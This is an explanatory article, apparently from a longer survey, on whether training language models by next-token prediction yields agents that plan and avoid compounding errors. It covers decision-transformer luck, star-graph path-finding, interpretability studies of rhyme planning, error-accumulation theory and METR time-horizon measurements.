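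Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this can select luck instead of skill. In their example, the players in the records choose equally often among three actions. A safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the records that end with a reward of 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

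2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the model already predicts those records exactly. The records of successful gambles leave out all the times the same action failed. As with the boxes, the model treats something set from outside, here the requested reward, as evidence about how events will turn out.

Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how chance events went. They instead sort the records into groups that give no information about those events, and label each record with its group's average result. In the gambling example, each group could contain all the records with the same action, and only the safe action's group would average 1. This change raised the score in the gambling game from −0.02 to 1.0, the maximum. It rose from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four, against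 an opponent that played partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), asking for a high reward favours actions with a chance of a very good result over actions with the best average result. It says the Decision Transformer finds the best policy only if chance plays almost no role or the requested reward matches what the best policy earns. But the second condition isn't sufficient, because the best policy in the gambling example earns exactly the requested reward of 1.

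Asking for success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The recorded players choose at random, so they win a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond and half the time after opening with a heart. A model trained on their games and asked for a win therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it opened with a diamond, it would pick two more and be certain to win. Its first move depends on how the random players would finish the game, even though the model itself would finish it better.

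Retraining the model on its own winning attempts corrects this. An opening diamond now always wins and an opening heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of the diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. In the gambling example, the same procedure would cut the share of gambles from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy if the model starts with some chance of taking every action and each attempt either succeeds or fails. But making winning attempts more likely is a simple form of reinforcement learning, so this method goes beyond predicting what people wrote.

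### Tests on language models

Douglas and colleagues used small networks and left full-scale language models to later work. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) later found that Google's Gemma 2 models, in games with several arms, tended to repeat actions that were already frequent in their input text. This resembles the repetition that Ortega and colleagues found, though it may have other causes. When that text contained up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning cut the share of frequent actions from 70% to 35%.

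Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models on similar games, some by imitating expert play and others by reinforcement learning. Both kinds did better overall than the original models but were more likely to fail badly early on, because they stopped trying other arms too soon.

A model must be able to tell its own words apart from other text before it can treat them as interventions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested this by measuring how spread out a model's predictions were as it read its own answers and those of four other models. The base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed almost no difference. The post-trained version made much more concentrated predictions when it read its own answers. In another model, OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token prediction,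 and reinforcement learning later strengthened it.

A model that recognises its own text may still treat it as evidence. More concentrated predictions could even mean the model relies more heavily on what it has already written. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and did not test agents whose text alternates between their own commands and tool output.

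## Can a model learn to plan by predicting one token at a time?

Training may never teach a model to predict the tokens that depend on a plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes this failure from one that people often confuse with it, in which a model that predicts well still drifts off course as it writes because small errors compound. A scaffold that checks each step and goes back after a mistake can sometimes correct drift, but it can't get a plan from a model that never learned to make one.

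A perfect next-token predictor exists for any kind of text, including text by people who plan. But whether training finds that predictor depends on what the model receives as input while it trains.

### A task with one hard choice

During training, a model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the text, even where it would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing. If the model gives the correct first word of an answer a probability of 1%, it incurs a high loss on that word, but it still predicts the second word from the correct first word.

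Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task in which this help does damage. The graph is a star, with several paths of equal length leading out from a central node. For example, one path might run 7, 12, 3, 40, 9 and another 7, 31, 25, 8, 16. The model receives the connections in random order (40→9, 7→31, 3→40 and so on), then the start, 7, and the goal, 9. It has to write the path from start to goal.

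With teacher forcing, nearly all of this path is easy to predict. Once the text contains 12, the model can find the connection that begins with 12 and copy the number after it, 3. It can get 40 and then 9 the same way, and it doesn't need to use the goal for any of these steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

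The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because two connections begin with 7. To choose between 12 and 31, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, 9, through 40 and 3 to 12. Learning to predict the later nodes could have helped it learn to do this, since they are the intermediate results of the trace. But the model already predicts them by copying, so their loss is close to 0 and training on them no longer helps it learn the backward search.

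The remaining loss is on a single token, and it doesn't fall with partial progress. If the model gets only two of the three look-ups right, it ends up at an arbitrary node and does no better than a guess. If training has to pick each look-up from ten candidate operations, only one of the 1,000 combinations lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search grows exponentially with the length of the path, assuming, among other things, that each step needs a different operation. If training can reuse one operation throughout, the search is far smaller.

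They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were Transformers, the standard design for language models. One of these was a small model trained from scratch, and the other was GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The third model, Mamba, has a recurrent design. The table shows the percentage of test graphs on which each model wrote the whole path correctly.

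| Paths × nodes per path, with the centre | Guessing | Small Transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The models chose a path at random and then followed it almost perfectly, except on the graphs with 20 paths, which were hard to fit even in training. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first step, the small Transformer made hardly any errors even on paths of 40 nodes, so errors building up along the path can't explain the failure.

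### Predicting several tokens at once

If copying earlier tokens uses up the training signal, removing those tokens should restore it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with identical placeholders, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved at least 97.8% of graphs in four of the six shapes they tried, but scored 0 on paths of 20 nodes and on stars with 20 paths. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards. The small Transformer solved only the simplest shape and Mamba solved none, because without the copying shortcut they mostly couldn't fit even the training data.

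Other training objectives also do better than next-token prediction on such tasks. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni et al., 2024) trained a model to fill in randomly hidden parts of mazes and their solutions. On mazes of 20 by 20 cells, this model found the shortest path every time, while a next-token model of the same size found it 20.6% of the time. On mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the scores were 93.8% and 18.8%. The two models also differed in their network design, although the next-token model used the design that suited it better.

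*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models, which start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, nearly solved the star graph with five paths of five nodes. Next-token models stayed at about 20% on the same task. The diffusion models, however, trained unstably.

Training a model to look further ahead doesn't always teach it to plan. One common method adds extra outputs to a model, each predicting a later token. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with four such outputs failed on the star with five paths of five nodes, while a model trained to predict the order of the coming tokens solved it perfectly. Adding predictions of later tokens can also make a model worse on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*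 (2025) compared three methods that do this, and all three made models worse at predicting the next token of short stories.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that small Transformers fail on the original task but disputed that next-token prediction is the cause. He found several minor changes that let them learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing.

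One change is to name any node on the correct path as the goal during training, instead of always the last one. When the named node is one or two steps from the centre, the model gets an easy version of the problem and can build up from there to the full one. Mixing graphs of different sizes has the same effect. Randomly hiding some of the earlier path nodes also works, because the model then has to bridge a gap of two or three connections. Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the search into smaller problems that the model can learn to solve separately. Some of these changes leave the copying shortcut fully available, so the shortcut can't be the whole cause of the failure.

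He also questions whether the task measures planning at all. In one experiment, the models first had to list the two ends of every path. They learned to write one end correctly but usually couldn't match it with the other, even though matching them only requires following connections, with no choice to make. He concludes that tracing a path through a shuffled list is the hard part.

All of his remedies stop working as the graphs grow. He argues, correctly, that their success on smaller graphs still refutes the claim that next-token prediction can't learn the task. But it doesn't show whether next-token prediction can learn long searches.

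### Rhymes chosen in advance

Models trained on ordinary text look ahead at least sometimes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It looked for features, patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to a word or concept.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments. The model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Normally the line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". The features therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words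 leading up to it.

Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model is planning for a later word if it has a feature that points to that word and suppressing the feature early on removes the word and changes both the next token and some of the text in between. If suppression works only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised by this test. Given the same first line, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions.

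The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the number 1 near the end of the line because programmers count from 0. A feature for that number was active before the model wrote the comma that comes before the sorting rule. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same program, the model wrote without planning ahead.

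Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, so the rhyme experiment can't show that prediction alone produces planning. The comparison of two versions of Gemma is better evidence for this. Nainani and colleagues found planning in the base model too, although it did worse than the post-trained version on tasks that required planning. They infer that post-training refined an ability that was already there.

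Look-ahead also increases with model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". Only the largest, the 14-billion-parameter model, consistently got "an" right, and it did worse when its "accountant" features were suppressed. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line often changed the rhyme, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had. Size isn't the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a rhyme feature that was active at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size, was not.

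### What log loss rewards

Training can reward looking ahead even though each loss measures the prediction of only one token. If an author wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming, a model that has already computed "accountant" will predict "an" better. A Transformer can also use what it computed at one token when it processes later ones, so training can adjust what it computes at the start of a line to reduce the loss at the end.

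However, training doesn't reward the model for steering a text towards tokens that are easy to predict, because the loss is calculated on recorded tokens, which the model's predictions don't change. Suppose half of all administrators fix a fault by restarting a service, after which the rest of the log is routine and adds a loss of 0.1. The other half edit a settings file, after which the rest of the log adds a loss of 3.0. A model that gives each choice a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the choice and 1.55 on the rest of the log. If it raised the probability of a restart to 0.9, its average loss on the choice would rise to 1.20. Its average loss on the rest would stay at 1.55, because half the logs would still record an edited file.

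A training objective is myopic if it gives no credit for how a choice affects what comes later. A model trained this way can still learn to prepare for a later step, because its data includes the work of people who did, such as poets setting up rhymes and programmers setting up function calls. But it gets no extra reward for finding a first move that makes the rest of a task easier if the people in its data didn't make that move.

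Reinforcement learning can provide this reward, since it scores the model's own attempts and each choice affects what follows. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may encourage planning more, though they didn't test this. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more doubtful, because a model that almost never produces a correct plan has few successes to learn from.

### Writing the steps down

The star graph becomes easy if the model writes out the search before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this by reversing the path, so the model started at the goal and worked back to the centre. Every node on the way has exactly one connection leading to it, so each prediction needs only one look-up. GPT-2 Large then solved at least 99.6% of the graphs of each shape in the table, including stars with 20 paths.

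Written steps help because each one has its own loss. If each of three look-ups has ten candidate operations, training can find the right operation for each look-up separately, which means considering at most 30 candidates instead of 1,000 combinations. Eran Malach proved a general result of this kind in 2023. As Bachmann and Nagarajan summarise it, next-token prediction can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided the training text spells out suitable intermediate steps before each answer.

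That condition is hard for training text to meet. In the original star task, the useful steps are all in the text, but they come after the choice they would have helped with. Models don't reliably find a good order on their own either. Frydenlund let his models list the nodes of the correct path in any order before answering. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made the task simple, but the models didn't discover this.

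Developers can add the missing planning steps to the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted later subgoals into the text so that the plan came first, and still trained the models by next-token prediction. The pretrained models then solved star graphs with two paths of ten nodes, using subgoals they generated themselves.

### From star graphs to large models

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested whether larger models can do the search without writing anything down. The models had to give only the first step. Depth is the number of nodes on a path after the centre, so the example with goal 9 has depth four. A model passed a depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths.

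A Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached depth three. After training on the task, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached depth five. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in its prompt, reached depth seven. The small model's success is consistent with the complete failure in the 2024 experiments, because the shortest paths in the 2024 tables had depth four, where the small model also fails. Xu and colleagues nonetheless present its success as a correction to the earlier result.

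Models trained only on problems of depth five solved some of depth eight, but models trained on depths six to eight did no better than guessing. The networks could therefore carry out deeper searches than they could learn from the final answer alone. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small Transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. When the training text spelled out the backward search, 20 updates were enough for depth 20.

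So the failure persists in large models under the conditions that produced it: a single depth, meaningless labels and no steps before the answer. Varied text rarely combines all three. It contains easy and hard versions of many problems, its words carry clues to what is coming, and some authors explain their reasoning before they give a result. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they haven't shown the failure in ordinary text generation. They conjecture that models will write stories with contrived endings because they never learn to plan a plot backwards.

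Frydenlund expects the problem to be absent or much weaker in complex tasks. That is plausible for tasks with many written examples of different lengths, but his remedies don't show that it holds for long searches. The counterexample still refutes the assumption that enough correct examples always produce a good predictor. Such a failure would be hard to notice in varied text, because rare tokens barely affect the average loss.

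An agent can usually write out its reasoning before it acts. If it has learned what to write, this avoids the limit on hidden search. The risk is greatest where training texts record an expert's commands but not the reasoning behind them. For example, an administrator may choose which disk to clear first to prevent a problem four commands later, but the log contains only the commands.

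## Do small errors add up over a long task?

An agent that can plan may still get a step wrong, and a long task gives it more chances to do so. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made this into an argument against autoregressive generation itself. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, uses e for the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

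P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls exponentially towards 0 as n grows, and LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### One error in a hundred steps

If each step an agent takes is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, then it gets all n steps of a task right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. Raising p to 0.999 increases the success rate at 100 steps to 90%, and the length it can complete half the time to 693 steps.

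Now suppose the agent with p = 0.99 repairs nine in ten of its errors, perhaps because a test fails or a command returns an error message. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error. Apart from the few extra steps that repairs take, this agent does as well as one with p = 0.999, although its predictions are no better than before.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions that errors in real systems are independent and can't be repaired. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong estimate and reach the right answer. By LeCun's definition, the wrong estimate doesn't count towards e, because a correct answer was still possible after it. Only irreversible mistakes count, such as deleting the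 only copy of a file, and these may be much rarer than mistakes in general.

It also matters whether errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent, because its errors are concentrated in half of the tasks.

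The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the task. If accuracy falls as the task goes on, the agent will do worse than the formula predicts using a value of p measured over the first few steps.

The same algebra can support an optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps that an agent completes with probability s:

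n = ln s / ln p

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability. Task length can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

### How training affects the errors

The error rate is an input to LeCun's formula. Behaviour cloning researchers instead ask how large the errors will be after training on a given number of expert recordings, and how much they will reduce the agent's performance.

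In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. A longer task offers more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps that the mistake can spoil. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of experts. At each step it leaves the road with probability 0.001, and it never gets back because no recording shows how. On a drive of 100 steps, it spends about 4.9 steps off the road on average. On a drive of 200 steps, the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many.

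One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert correct it, much as in the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed. The learner then sees how to recover from its mistakes. If a single wrong action does only limited damage once the expert takes over again, the total damage grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. But this requires an expert available during training.

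Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with log loss on recordings alone can often do as well. The table gives their upper bounds, without constant factors, on how much less reward the learner earns than an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Here n is the number of steps, m the number of recordings, N the number of candidate models and R the largest possible total reward. If each step has its own network, N counts the candidates for a single step.

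| Reward | One network for all steps | A separate network for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R | R ln N / m | n R ln N / m |
| Up to 1 at every step | n ln N / m | n² ln N / m |

The number of steps drops out of the bound in the upper left cell, which requires three conditions:

- The same network must choose the action at every step, as a language model does for every token.
- One of the candidates must match the expert exactly.
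- The total reward must have a fixed limit, such as 1 for a finished repair and 0 for a failed one, however many commands the repair takes.

This is consistent with the algebra of compounding, which assumes that the error rate per step, e, is the same for long tasks as for short ones. The bound limits the error over a whole recording, so the average error per step must shrink as the recordings get longer. But the bound covers only tasks like those in the recordings, so it doesn't apply to an agent that trains on 50-step tasks and then runs for 1,000 steps.

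Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, varying how long each task lasted. With the reward scaled to the task's length, the learner's shortfall stayed the same for the robot as the task got longer, and shrank slightly for the game. In simplified text-generation experiments, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear-cut. Their theory is less favourable when the expert's choices vary at random. In that case, if the possible reward grows with the number of steps, the shortfall can unavoidably grow with the square of that number, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

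The condition that one candidate matches the expert exactly is the hardest to meet. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens without it. Let D be the Hellinger distance between the trained model and the expert, the measure that limits how much worse the model's texts can score, and let D_best be the distance for the best candidate. One would like a guarantee of the form

D² ≤ C × D_best² + s

where s shrinks to 0 as the training data grows. They proved that for any training objective that adds up a loss for each token, C must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With plain log loss, C can even be infinite in the worst case.

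A simplified example with texts of 1,000 tokens shows how minimizing log loss can select the wrong candidate. Candidate A writes exactly like the expert except on one text in 10,000, where its loss exceeds the expert's by 5 per token. Averaged over all texts, the excess is 0.5 per text. Candidate B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess of 0.0004 per token, or 0.4 per text. Training selects B because its loss is lower. But A's average score can fall short of the expert's by at most 0.0001 of the scoring scale, while B's can fall short by about a third of the scale because its small errors accumulate over each text.

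The training data contains enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a statistical method that keeps C constant at any length, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can keep C constant for a simple class of models.

Real language models probably resemble this less favourable case, because no network of limited size can match all the text on the internet. A small model trained on a larger model's output may not be able to match that output either. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that any particular model's errors grow this way. The factor C multiplies the best candidate's distance, and a larger network can reduce that distance, so a model may handle quite long tasks before the growth becomes noticeable.

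### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Seeing how errors accumulate requires separating them from planning failures, so Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, it also receives a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model gets the plan from the words and the knowledge from the dictionary, so it only has to carry out the steps.

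Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than small ones that were nearly as accurate on the first turn.

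Accuracy per turn fell over the runs. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes carried forward. One possible cause was the growing length of the text. Another was that the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

The researchers separated the two by replacing the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which shows that length alone has an effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect. But each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the largest models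 were also affected.

This is expected of a good text predictor, which continues a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, as in the example of the expert and amateur repairers. Larger models may be even better at picking up on this pattern. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate can therefore be too optimistic for a model that answers directly.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, with that reasoning switched on, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models may also have worked on each turn more independently because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason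 first, which supports the second explanation. Asking a model to check its own answers did not completely solve the problem, and neither did prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers at once without it. Using reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 additions. All these models are from 2025.

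An agent with tools could run a program to add the numbers, so the task understates what such a system can do. The scoring also gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, so the results are less informative about agents that can undo their actions. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and web research.

### METR's time horizons

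Real tasks mix planning, execution and repair. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures how long such tasks can be before AI agents start to fail. It has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by the time people need. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. It isn't how long the agent itself runs.

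*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The uncertainty is large even below that limit. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". One reason is that METR has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The estimates also depend on how they are calculated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)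 reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

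A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose much as METR had assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

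METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

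### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a measure doesn't address reliability, and that nobody has the data to say what the curves look like at 95% or 99% success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

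The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that would connect the two figures. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The success rate for a task of length t is

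S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% of it.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. METR's curve falls earlier than Ord's but also flattens out more. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's model gives a success rate of 0.1%, while a logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons gives about 21%. Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve puts it at about 7 seconds. These predictions are extrapolations, not measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also notes that both of METR's horizons come from a single fitted curve. The gap between them therefore partly reflects the shape METR chose.

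Fithian's result is a more direct objection. If an agent's half-life were 30 minutes, its success rate should fall from 95% on 2-minute tasks to 50% on 30-minute tasks. He found almost no change in difficulty over that range.

In OpenAI's own research work, agents' estimated success rate also falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. According to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), agents in October 2026 completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a constant failure rate would predict success rates for them of 21% in October (0.46 squared) and 5% in March.

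Agents may do better than predicted because they recover from errors, or because some tasks are harder than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even if the failure rate were constant within each kind of work, the average success rate would fall more slowly than Ord's model predicts, as it did for the agent whose errors were concentrated in half of its tasks. A curve averaged over many tasks therefore can't show whether agents repair their mistakes. Finding out would require records of individual runs that show each error and what happened after it.

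METR's tasks may also make errors look easier to repair than they are in real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of the tasks penalize a mistake. If a failed attempt carries no penalty, an agent can try again until a test passes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

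The leading agents in these measurements had all been trained with reinforcement learning, so their horizons don't show what prediction alone can achieve. This training addresses the weakness that Ross and Bagnell identified. A model that practises on its own attempts meets the situations its mistakes lead to, and it earns a higher score if it recovers. Sinha and colleagues note that as early as 2015, researchers proposed using reinforcement learning to teach language models to correct errors in their own output instead of adding to them.

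## How well do models trained only by prediction perform as agents?

A base model continues text and has not been trained to carry out requests. Given the prompt "Free 20 gigabytes on this disk", it may write another, similar instruction, as if continuing a list of exercises. Researchers therefore seldom run base models as agents. When they do, they put worked examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of text to produce.

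### Base models with examples in the prompt

The first results with this method were encouraging. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, one or two examples in which short written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. In a text game about household chores, PaLM's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of an agent trained by imitation for that game. On a simulated shopping site, its success rate was 10 points higher than that of agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning.

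SayCan, also from 2022, used PaLM to choose the next step for a kitchen robot. It multiplied the probability PaLM gave each step's description by an estimate of the chance that the robot could carry out the step at that moment. PaLM was trained only by prediction, but the system as a whole was not, because the estimates came from reinforcement learning.

Today's agents act through tool calls, and small base models are very bad at these. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Given a request and a description of a function, each model had to write a call with exactly the right arguments. The base models averaged 1.5%, while the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 85.0%. Adding examples to the prompt raised the base models' average only to 1.7%, although it raised their average on school arithmetic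 from 20.4% to 45.0%.

Rank and colleagues then gave AI agents up to ten hours on a single graphics processor to train each base model by any method. The models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on the function calls. Such brief training probably taught the models the format of a call more than how to understand requests. But the scores varied widely between runs, and because the agents could choose the training method, the result can't be credited to prediction.

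Larger base models can do more. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives results for four of them on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python programs. With three examples in the prompt, Xiaomi's base model fixed 30.8% of the bugs, Kimi K2 fixed 28.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1 fixed 24.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fixed only 9.4%, and according to the report, it didn't follow the format of the examples.

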